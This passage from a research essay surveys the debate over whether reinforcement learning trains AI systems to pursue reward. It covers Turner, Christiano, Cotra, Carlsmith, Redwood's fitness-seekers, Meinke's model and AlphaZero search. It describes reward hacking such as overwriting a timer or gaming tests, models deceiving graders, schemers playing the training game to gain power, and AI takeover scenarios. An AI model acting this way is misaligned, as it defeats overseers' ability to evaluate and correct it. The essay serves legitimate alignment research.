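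One counterexample is enough to show that selecting for X doesn't always produce an agent that aims at X, but it doesn't show that such an agent is unlikely. Turner claims only that the selection argument can't establish its conclusion alone. The analogy with human evolution also fits language models less well than robots. For almost all of human evolution, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour thoughts about it. Language models are trained on text about reward before their first reinforcement learning update.

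Turner's second reply doesn't rely on evolution. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so it doesn't favour agents that pursue reward itself. This holds as long as the three always occur together. With faulty tests, a coding agent can get reward without writing working code, but seldom without passing the tests, so even poor environments may lead a policy to pursue passing tests but not reward itself.

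### Why an agent might refuse the button

The essay's most ambitious argument is that a capable agent would protect itself from becoming a reward optimizer. A robot that cares about putting trash away, and understands how training works, can foresee that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button instead. It leaves the button alone because less trash would then get put away. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal other than reward. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead (stimulate their own reward system directly) for the same reason, since they already care about other things, such as their dogs.

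This argument works only if the robot comes to care about trash before it understands the button well enough to be tempted, and if it thinks ahead about its own training. If it first presses the button by accident, training will strengthen the habit whether or not the robot would have approved. Foresight can also lead to instrumental reward-seeking, where the robot scores well in training to protect its current values, and the argument against pressing the button doesn't rule that out.

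The human evidence is disputed too. A commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, suspected that most people avoid drugs because drugs are a bad way of getting reward over a lifetime, and that many would wirehead if they could do it reliably. Another commenter pointed to obesity, which spread as food became more rewarding. Turner himself guesses in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they needed the calories. That is nearly the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. He does not equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values around reward alongside their main ones. Still, his guess fits poorly with his use of humans as the example of learners that mostly want things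 other than reward.

### How far the claim extends

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had already conceded that AIXI is an exception, and he expects it to kill its operators and then wirehead forever unless they give it something like a constant reward. But he thinks this exception has no practical relevance, because he knows of no real training process that becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

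Turner doesn't extend the concession to tree search that uses a neural network to evaluate positions. He suspects that the deciding factor is how much of a system's computation is search at the moment of acting. Gwern Branwen disputes this. Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, because the theorems assume a learner that tries everything.

Readers have interpreted Turner's claim in several ways. A commenter in a 2023 discussion separated three questions. The first is whether the system will fail to maximize the reward function it trained on, or only the number its reward module outputs. The second is whether "maximize" refers to an explicit aim or just to behaviour that looks like maximizing. The third is whether the claim covers only today's systems or also much more capable ones. The commenter took Turner's main claim to be that a system will not, in general, rewrite its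 reward module to output the largest possible number, however capable it becomes. Under this reading, a system could still pursue high scores by any means other than tampering with the module.

### Researchers who optimize for reward

A reply by Max H, a pseudonymous writer who is not the author Max Harms, prompted that discussion. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrow version of Turner's thesis, that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. It then points out that the researchers who invent training methods do pursue reward. They want systems that score as high as possible, and methods that use little computing power and work in many domains.

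Max H guessed from this that a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than the policies of Langosco and colleagues. Dreamer is a general-purpose method whose designers worked hard to make it good at maximizing, whereas Langosco and colleagues only needed policies good enough to study.

Turner agreed that the point was worth making and said he might take up a bet about Dreamer. But he had come to think that the selection people apply is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. A rough calculation supports him. Choosing the best of 1,000 training runs conveys about 10 bits of information, far less than the training updates put into a network, and a researcher who looks only at scores can't tell a policy that pursues reward from one that pursues cheese. However, researchers also decide whether a system plans and what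 it plans with, and they can deliberately build reward into that planning.

Max H also described a human captive whom aliens train to predict alien text by operating on the captive's brain after each wrong answer. A careless instructor leaves the answer key in view, and the captive copies from it to avoid more surgery. The captive games the aliens' metric without valuing it. One commenter objected that the captive already had values before the training, unlike an untrained AI. In 2023 Max H doubted that any existing system had values.

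### The essay on reward hacking

By 2025 language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered on 19 December 2025, in the essay the commenters above were discussing. He argues that what people had called "reward hacking" was almost entirely specification gaming, not reward optimization. He had already acknowledged in an earlier comment that such models optimize for something, such as passing the tests. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never rewrote its reward function, as evidence that reward optimization is rare.

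That experiment is evidence only about tampering, as Turner acknowledges. Reward optimization also includes choosing ordinary actions because they earn reward, and nobody has a reliable test for why a model chose an action. When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. In the LessWrong version of the essay, Turner concludes without qualification that language models are not trying to maximize their reward signals. On his own site, the same sentence begins "As best we can tell", which fits the evidence better.

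The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then purposely take misaligned actions to score well. This doesn't contradict Turner's classification, because specification gaming can have any motive. But a long list of examples of specification gaming can't show that the models lack a reward motive.

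In some cases, it is unclear whether a behaviour counts as reward tampering. One commenter recalled a model that, when asked to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another thought the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function. Everitt and colleagues would still call feeding false inputs to a reward function tampering.

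Another commenter asked why the distinction matters when the two kinds of model so rarely behave differently. The answer in the thread was that it changes what developers should do. If a model optimizes its reward, developers have more reason to secure the reward function and less reason to worry that the model will learn some unrelated goal. A reward signal might also exist after release, if developers let models keep learning in use.

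### What Turner withdrew, and what he predicts

In the December 2025 essay, Turner gives up one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's primary goal only if it began early in reinforcement learning, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, similarly, come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He now says that he was picturing a robot and didn't yet understand language models well. They learn the concept of reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts, so they can already have thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen.

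This large concession moves language models from the first row of the table above to one of the others, and it disrupts the order of events that the argument about refusing the button depends on. The conceptual point is unaffected, but the prediction now depends mostly on whether other motives outcompete reward-seeking for credit. Turner has added a remark to the 2022 essay that the question is ultimately empirical.

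Turner gives the concession as one of three reasons he thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that pretraining text is full of the idea that smart AIs are always trying to get reward, so a model that identifies as a smart AI may try to get reward too. The third is that models have turned out to be much easier to steer than he expected, including toward reward. A developer could tell a model to prioritize reward, or train it on answers it wrote under that instruction.

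He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has set out two questions that could prove him wrong. The first resolves yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward signal without the task and the task without more reward signal, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
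- The behaviour emerged from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Unintended ways of completing the task don't count.

The second question is about whether the stereotype causes the behaviour. It resolves yes if the first question does and at least one of three further findings holds. Researchers might replicate the result in a model trained on no text about AI. They might remove the stereotype of badly behaved AI, using a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable, and find that the behaviour persists. Or a credible analysis might trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

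The third condition of the first question is hard to meet and not entirely clear, since overwriting a timer might count as deceiving the process that assigns reward. A model could study its grader before every answer and write whatever it would score highly, but never interfere with the grading. That model would be a reward-seeker by Højmark and colleagues' definition, but it would not contradict Turner's prediction.

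## The view that training selects for policies that seek reward

Turner's prediction depends on training reinforcing other motives more than reward-seeking. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in a comment under the 2022 essay. He agreed that a trained policy probably isn't purely optimizing anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy like "choose the actions I expect to be rewarded" tends to outscore "try to complete the task", so he usually expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

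The difference in score comes from flawed grading. Suppose one programming problem in twenty has a test that accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that always writes correct code passes at most 95% of the problems, while an equally skilled agent that works out what the tests accept can pass them all. If a policy sometimes reasons about what is correct and sometimes about what the tests accept, the updates will on average favour its reasoning about the tests. With perfect tests the two agents score the same, and this argument gives no reason to expect one over the other.

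Christiano also doubted that a policy must already be thinking about reward before training can teach it to. GPT-3, an early language model, presumably had to start from statistical associations between words, and gradient descent still taught it something like their meanings. Training also doesn't depend on a lucky discovery, because reward and task completion differ in ordinary training unless developers grade with extraordinary care.

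Turner replied that a policy's higher score is a reason to expect training to produce it, but doesn't explain how training would do so. An agent rewarded for leaving mazes has to tell exits from walls, because its moves depend on the difference. None of its moves depend on the register that holds its reward, so there is no similar reason to expect training to produce a computation about the register. This argument is convincing for a maze but less convincing for a coding agent with a faulty test, because the rewarded answer then depends on the grader, and the agent can't reliably find it without some idea of what the grader will accept.

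### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra turns the argument into a detailed scenario. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of hard tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex becomes able to do scientific research on its own. By then it also knows that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its human graders tend to get wrong. Cotra calls this knowledge situational awareness, and compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

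A model like this can get more reward by exploiting its graders' mistakes than by being honest, because, Cotra argues, honesty loses reward every time the graders are wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably have got more reward by keeping quiet. Modern graders also make errors and have biases, and they notice some parts of Alex's work more than others, so Alex could put its effort into those parts. Cotra calls exploiting graders in these ways "playing the training game".

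When Magma's researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they add similar cases to the training data and penalize the deception. Cotra expects this to remove the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for, but to leave the behaviour that fools them.

The scenario makes three simplifying assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training scales far enough to automate science, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three hold, but uses the first and third as a starting point for discussion without claiming they are true.

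Cotra's argument gives good reason to expect that the highest-scoring policy won't be perfectly honest, but less reason to expect that its goal will be reward. A collection of habits, such as flattering one kind of grader and hiding bad news from another, could earn just as much reward on the training tasks. Cotra would reply that when the tasks are this varied and the required performance is this high, no model can memorize the right habit for every situation, so training builds general understanding. But a model can use a general understanding of its graders to pursue many goals, and Cotra leaves Alex's motive open. In the scenario, Alex tries to take control whether its goal is reward or something else.

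### Reward as an end and reward as a means

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes these motives. It defines a training-gamer as a model that understands how people are training it and optimizes for reward on the episode. "Reward" here loosely means whatever signal the training process uses to calculate its updates. An "episode" is roughly the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimize, which may differ from what engineers call an episode.

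Some training-gamers want this reward for its own sake. Others want it because a model that scores well keeps its goals, or reaches a position where it can gain power later. Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for models that play the training game to get power for themselves or for other AIs. A model that only wants reward on the current episode can also lie to its graders, and could try to take over if it thought the episode would last long enough.

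The case for expecting schemers rests largely on how many goals could lead to scheming. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, then almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training. Far fewer goals would lead a model to do well for other reasons. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human, if developers train it with baseline methods on diverse, long, real-world tasks. This estimate is subjective and covers only scheming, not the chance that a model will come to value reward in itself.

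Carlsmith also gives several reasons for comfort:

- A schemer has to keep working out why good performance serves its long-term goal and look out for chances to defect. This reasoning costs time and could lower its score.
- Playing along may not protect the goal, since training goes on adjusting the network anyway.
- Before the model understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it costs reward.

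All three are less reassuring if the model wants reward on the episode for its own sake. Such a model can skip most of the extra reasoning and has no distant goal to protect, and its goal never gives it a reason to sacrifice reward.

### Why different motives can score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, generalized this comparison in what they call the behavioral selection model. They start with cognitive patterns, meaning any piece of a model's computation that influences what it does. A pattern survives training if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. To find out which patterns survive, they draw a causal graph of what those actions lead to. For the coding agent, one path through the graph looks like this:

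$$\text{code}\;\to\;\text{tests pass}\;\to\;\text{high reward}\;\to\;\text{reinforcement}\;\to\;\text{influence in deployment}\;\to\;\text{long-term power}$$

A pattern could aim at any point on this path. A pattern that aims at long-term power belongs to a schemer. Mallen calls a pattern a fitness-seeker if it aims at influence in deployment or at something just before that on the path, such as reward. Patterns can also aim at earlier points, such as passing a certain kind of test or pleasing a certain kind of user. One such pattern won't earn high reward everywhere, but a large enough bundle of them might. Mallen and Shlegeris call this bundle a kludge.

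Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges can all behave the same way in training. When a test expects a wrong answer, the schemer returns it to get deployed, the reward-seeker returns it for the reward, and the kludge returns it because it has a habit of matching the tests. All three get the same score and therefore the same reinforcement. They are equally fit only as long as the kludge has a habit for every situation that comes up, and the schemer never makes a mistake or wastes too much effort on its plans. After deployment, they may behave differently.

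When two motives earn equal reward, something else must decide between them. One possibility is how common each motive was when reinforcement learning began. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized mixture of fixed policies, in which training changes only how often each policy is active. It proves that under gradient ascent, policies with less than the highest expected reward die out. If several policies tie for the highest, the ratio of a more common one to a less common one keeps growing, so tied policies stay equally common only if they start that way.

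They also tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, which they fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label, and each character appeared about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards the model always behaved as Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. Training had selected a policy that behaved worse outside training, even though the model had lost nothing it needed to answer the B questions. The researchers had built both characters into the model beforehand, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary training.

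The 2026 post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the alignment research group Geodesic, applies the same mathematics to motives. In one example, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking produce runs that look identical and succeed equally often in training, but they lead to different behavior elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate, and this determines how the model behaves outside training.

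### Fitness-seekers

A simple, general motive could aim at other points on the path besides reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally well to several related kinds of agent. Like reward-seekers, these agents each have a single goal that applies in every training environment, and they don't need the schemer's extra reasoning about why fitness is useful.

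Besides the model that seeks reward on the episode, Mallen describes one that seeks only the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow that action. The two behave identically when a language model gets a single reward at the end, but they can behave differently in other setups. PPO, for instance, usually stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one step. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no more reinforcement, so a policy that takes risks for very large returns can lose out to one that seeks reinforcement. GRPO scores attempts against each other, so training would also reinforce an attempt that lowered the others' scores.

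An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that shapes the deployed model, and it will give up reward if that helps. If developers truthfully offered a model complete control over its reward in an isolated container, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then retrain it. An influence-seeker would decline, because taking the reward would get it replaced. It would not count as a reward optimizer under Turner's test, though the same selection that produced it could have produced one.

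Mallen worries that if developers use this kind of test to keep training away the reward-seekers they can see, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. A model may also not believe that the offer is honest.

Mallen also thinks a schemer might turn into an influence-seeker. Part of a schemer's network has to check whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the check is never needed and might atrophy. But as Redwood Research acknowledges in a footnote, an influence-seeker's willingness to sacrifice reward could atrophy for the same reason. The argument better explains why schemers might be rare than which fitness-seeker would replace them.

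This result complicates the question of when reward becomes the goal, because selection could reliably produce fitness-seekers without determining whether they want reward or something close to it.

### Meinke's model of training on many environments

Alexander Meinke tried to work out when selection would favour thinking about reward over learning each task directly. In *Physics of RL*, he classifies every attempt at a task by whether or not it involves reward-seeking reasoning. In environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that it does, $s_i$ the expected reward when it does and $\ell_i$ the expected reward when it doesn't. The overall expected reward is

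$$J_i=p_i s_i+(1-p_i)\,\ell_i.$$

Meinke calls $\ell_i$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. The difference $s_i-\ell_i$ is the skill gap. If a policy scores 0.9 when it thinks about the grader and 0.6 when it doesn't, the gap is 0.3.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and Meinke makes each a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of one adjustable parameter: $p=\sigma(z)$, $s=\sigma(x)$ and $\ell=\sigma(y)$. In a single environment, following the slope of $J$ then gives

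$$\dot z=p(1-p)(s-\ell),\qquad \dot x=\alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \dot y=\alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell),$$

where a dot means the rate of change. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as the skill gap is positive. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and levels off as it approaches 1. The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_\ell$, which Meinke calls learnabilities, set how quickly the two skills improve relative to the growth of reward-seeking itself.

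Training can favor reward-seeking in two ways. Reward-seeking may score higher from the start and keep its lead long enough to become common. Or it may start with the same score but improve quickly enough to pull ahead, for example because a policy that works out what the grader rewards finds good strategies sooner. Habits closely fitted to one environment could also beat reward-seeking, since they may lead to the best strategy faster.

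With many environments, progress in one can also help in another:

$$\dot z_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-\ell_j).$$

The transfer coefficient $C_{ij}$ measures how much learning to think about reward in environment $j$ encourages a model to do the same in environment $i$. Each of the two skills has its own transfer coefficients. If a model learns on coding problems to ask what the hidden tests check, it might also start asking what the marking scheme rewards when it writes essays. But a habit of hard-coding three answers won't help it with essays.

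This leads to Meinke's main prediction that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The prediction holds in the model if reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Under those conditions, reward-seeking wins if there are enough environments, however rare it is at first. Plotting the number of environments needed against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line. Meinke got the same pattern in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills, learnabilities and similarity to one another.

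Meinke warns against taking the details seriously and lists several assumptions as unrealistic. One is that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. Another is that transfers from different environments add up. A third is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a policy do the task while thinking about reward. But someone who becomes a better programmer will presumably also get better at writing programs to please an examiner. Meinke notes that dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

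### From one attempt in a thousand to half of them

A simpler model shows how long selection might take. In replicator dynamics, which biologists use to study competing types in a population, each type grows in proportion to its success, so that $\dot p=p(1-p)(s-\ell)$. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at the rate $s-\ell$. Suppose that 0.1% of a policy's attempts initially involve reward-seeking ($p=0.001$), and that these succeed with probability $s=0.9$, against $\ell=0.6$ for the rest. The log-odds start at $\ln(0.001/0.999)$, or about −6.9, and rise by 0.3 per unit of time. They reach zero, an even split, after about 23 time units.

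But the local skill will probably improve in the meantime. Suppose it grows along an S-shaped curve, at a rate proportional to the share of attempts that use it, while the reward-seeking skill stays at 0.9. The gap starts to shrink immediately, so the local skill can still prevail even if it needs more than 23 time units to catch up. If the local skill would take 40 time units to get from 0.6 to 0.9 when every attempt uses it, reward-seeking peaks at about 16% of attempts and then declines. Reward-seeking takes over only if that improvement would take more than about 55 time units.

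A faster local skill, which needs only 10 time units, keeps reward-seeking below 0.4% in a single environment. The next table adds more environments of the same kind, with weak transfer between them. Each environment adds a tenth of its effect to every other.

| Number of environments | Peak share of reward-seeking if only the reasoning about reward transfers | Peak share if local skills transfer equally well |
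|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.35% |
| 30 | 14% | 0.35% |
| 50 | Takes over | 0.35% |

The middle column shows Meinke's prediction on a small scale. In the last column, adding environments makes no difference because it speeds up both sides of the race by the same factor. The number of environments therefore matters only because of the difference between the two kinds of transfer.

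Replicator dynamics also overstate how quickly a rare behaviour grows. Under gradient ascent on $J$, the equation for $\dot z$ multiplies the skill gap by $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny, because a policy rarely gets rewarded for something it rarely does. With the skills fixed at 0.9 and 0.6, reaching an even split takes about 3,400 time units under gradient ascent, compared with 23 under replicator dynamics. Making the starting share ten times smaller adds about 8 time units under replicator dynamics, but makes the wait about ten times longer under gradient ascent, so the local skill has far more time to catch up.

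Rare behaviors are even harder to reinforce in real training, because it uses a limited number of sampled attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer, which was occasionally the better choice. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, the agents learned it in none of 90 training runs. Training kept rewarding the key and cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. A reward-seeking thought that occurs in one attempt in a thousand is rarer than the switch was, and could disappear in the same way before training reinforced it.

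A lot therefore depends on how often models think about reward before large-scale reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining on text about AI could make such thoughts much more common than one in a thousand, and fine-tuning could make them more or less common. A frontier run also samples far more attempts than a small experiment, so even rare thoughts would turn up more often. When behaviors get different scores, how common each one is at the start doesn't have to decide the final outcome. In one of Geodesic's examples, honest work scores 0.8 on average and cheating scores 1. A policy that starts out rarely cheating first learns to do honest work, but cheating becomes dominant if training goes on long enough.

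### How varied frontier training is

Few public figures exist for the number of environments used in frontier training, and those available mostly describe research projects. *TRON* (2026) has 520 environments for visual reasoning, covering five groups of abilities. Each environment can generate new problems and score them exactly. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the usual benchmarks for agents that learn one task after another have at most hundreds of tasks.

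Neither figure shows how many environments a leading laboratory uses, but the argument for variety in *TRON* also applies to those laboratories. Developers can't identify in advance which abilities a future task will need, so the simplest precaution is to train on as many as possible. Anyone who wants a generally capable model therefore has a reason to use more varied environments, which are associated with reward-seeking in Meinke's model.

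But the number of environments can be misleading, because a thousand versions of the same puzzle might teach a policy little more than ten would. The evidence on how well training transfers is mixed. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of environments for reinforcement learning, reports that training on code alone lowers performance on mathematics by 3.31%, but it also cites evidence that procedurally generated reasoning puzzles improve reasoning well beyond the puzzles themselves. Using different prompt templates in training and evaluation can severely reduce transfer. In the experiments on visual reasoning, training on one group of environments carried over better to tasks that needed the same ability than to tasks that merely looked similar.

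All of this evidence is about the transfer of ordinary skills. If reasoning about graders transferred only as well as those skills, the last column of the table above would apply, and variety would not favour reward-seeking. Broad transfer of ordinary skills therefore does not support Meinke's prediction, and could even count against it.

Meinke suggests measuring the two kinds of transfer in small language models. Researchers would create environments where thinking about reward helps, and fine-tune a model until it thinks about reward often enough for training to reinforce the habit. They would then train on each environment alone and check whether reward-seeking spreads to the others faster than local skills do. They could also train on increasingly large sets of environments and check whether reward-seeking becomes dominant from a smaller starting share. Meinke thinks existing training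 runs would be hopelessly difficult to analyse this way because nobody could isolate one assumption at a time.

### Whether seeking reward is the simpler policy

The rule "do whatever gets rewarded" leaves out most of what a policy needs to know to get reward. That omission is why it seems much shorter than thousands of separate habits, which is part of the selection argument's appeal. In chess, for example, a policy that works out that winning is rewarded must still know how to play. It must also know what each grader rewards. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made the related objection that if reward-seeking depends on local skill, a policy might do better to develop that skill further and skip the reasoning about reward. Developers who penalize long chains of reasoning make that extra reasoning a greater disadvantage.

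The same commenter saw that the difficulty of learning could instead favor reward-seeking. If local skills are hard to learn and reward-seeking carries over to every task, it might be the easier way to reach a given level of performance, however rare it was at first. Either effect is possible in principle, and which one applies may vary by task. Working out what a grader rewards is little help in a game with clear rules, but it could help a lot with an essay scored by a learned reward model.

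Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about how much simpler a different goal could make a model. Whatever its goal, a capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to understand the world. One of these goals can therefore be simpler than another only in how much it takes to direct the model's motivation at the relevant concept. Carlsmith made this argument about schemers, but it applies equally to a model that wants reward for its own sake.

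Training could also strengthen general patterns other than reward-seeking. Another commenter observed that arithmetic works across many environments too, though it is not a form of reward-seeking. The general motive to do as asked is a more serious alternative. It received as much credit as reward-seeking in the toy model of Turner's robot, and fine-tuning on examples of helpful behaviour makes it common before reinforcement learning starts. Meinke's division into reward-seeking and local skill does not treat this motive as a separate category.

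Reward-seeking has an advantage over this rival only where the grader and the instructions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2% of tasks, that reward-seeking earns full reward on those tasks and following instructions earns none, and that the two do equally well on everything else. The gap is then 0.02 instead of 0.3. Even under replicator dynamics, reward-seeking would need about 345 time units to grow from 0.1% to half of all attempts, 15 times as long as before.

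Even a small gap favours reward-seeking if training lasts long enough, which is why Cotra stresses that human graders make systematic errors. Developers can shrink the gap by fixing their graders or by using inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader. A model that follows instructions can then take the same high-scoring actions as a reward-seeker, so it no longer loses reward by doing what it was told. Redwood Research lists this among the reasons that fitness-seekers are far from certain to emerge.

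## Does tree search make reward the goal?

The selection argument is about goals that training might build into a policy. When a program searches through possible futures before it acts, its designers supply part of the goal themselves by deciding what it searches for. AlphaZero combines such a search with a trained network. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, argues that AlphaZero optimizes only reward. Turner argues that it doesn't optimize reward, although they agree about how the program works.

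### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs, $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$. For a position $s$, $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, the program runs a number of simulations (800 in training) on a tree of positions that starts from the current one. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest value of

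$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that included this move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is an exploration bonus that increases with $P$ and shrinks as the search visits the move more often.

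When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once. The program passes this value, $v$, back up the path and includes it in the average $Q$ of every move along the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In training, it picks its move at random according to these probabilities, and in matches it plays the most visited move.

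AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. At the end of a game the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. The trainer then goes back through the positions of the game and adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, which are usually better, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

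The reward is the win or loss. It trains $v$, and it also scores any simulation that reaches the end of a game, where the program uses the rules instead of the network. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so simulations from the opening almost never get that far, and the search averages predictions of reward. Near the end of the game, it increasingly averages real results.

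### A cache or an evaluator

Branwen's argument starts from what this kind of search does with unlimited time. The tree grows until it contains every line of play to the end, so its leaves hold real results and errors in $v$ no longer affect the choice. On this view, the network is only a cache, a store of approximate answers to a calculation that would take too long to do in full, and adding a cache doesn't change which function is being computed.

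Branwen also points out that these programs give up stones or territory when ahead to make the win safer, and take large risks when behind. This makes sense if the search passes back only wins and losses, but would be odd if the program pursued territory or captures for their own sake.

Turner would treat AlphaZero as an exception, like AIXI, if most of its optimization came from explicit search on reward. He thinks it doesn't, because the search relies on a learned evaluation. Training an evaluator on a reward signal and then improving it with search doesn't guarantee that the whole system optimizes that signal. The system could instead optimize something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

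Those examples differ in whether play can reveal the program's goal. Capturing a piece sometimes loses the game, so an observer could detect a program that aimed at captures by watching it play. Winning can't conflict with AlphaZero's reward, because the reward is +1 exactly when the program wins. Someone would have to change the scoring to find out whether AlphaZero aims at winning or at reward.

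Suppose engineers take a fully trained AlphaZero and change its search to score a loss as +1 and a win as −1, but leave the network unchanged. In the endgame, where simulations reach real results, the program would play to lose. In the opening it would still play to win, because $v$ still predicts results under the old scoring. Only retraining would make it play to lose from the first move. Branwen's description therefore fits the endgame better, where the search uses the new reward function directly, while Turner's fits the opening, where the search relies on a network trained on the old one.

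### A capture that loses

A choice between two moves shows how the amount of search changes the goal a program appears to have. Move A captures a piece, and the network gives the resulting position a value of 0.6 for the program. Move B captures nothing, and the network values its position at 0.2. With correct play afterwards, A loses (−1) and B wins (+1).

A search that looks one move ahead compares 0.6 with 0.2 and plays A, while a search that follows both moves to the end of the game compares −1 with +1 and plays B. Someone who saw only the one-move search play might conclude that it likes capturing pieces.

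Real searches fall in between, and early errors take a while to wash out of an average. Suppose the first 300 simulations through A stop short of the end and return 0.6, and all later ones reach the end and return −1. After $k$ of these later simulations, the average for A is

$$Q_A=\frac{300\times0.6-k}{300+k},$$

which falls below B's 0.2 only when $k$ is greater than 100. By then A has more than 400 visits. Since AlphaZero chooses by visit count in a match, B needs even more, and a budget of 800 simulations runs out first. (The exploration bonus changes the exact numbers, because it sends more simulations to the neglected move.)

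The network learns values from positions that occur in games, so training may not correct its mistakes about positions the program avoids. If the program plays A and loses, the result lowers the network's values for the positions that followed. But if the search finds B in time, the game never reaches those positions, and the network may keep its mistaken value of 0.6 for A.

### How much of the strength comes from search

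Turner's criterion depends on where most of the optimization comes from. DeepMind measured something close to this for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports a tournament that included the network without search, playing its most probable move each turn. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 with search. With a gap of 200 points, the stronger player wins about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000.

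*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) suggests, based on this gap, that better policy networks can't easily replace search. Experiments in *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) support this view. Every search method tested clearly beat the network alone, including one that builds no tree and instead adjusts the policy during the simulated games. Full tree search was only about 20 Elo points stronger than that method, so looking ahead seems to matter more than the tree itself.

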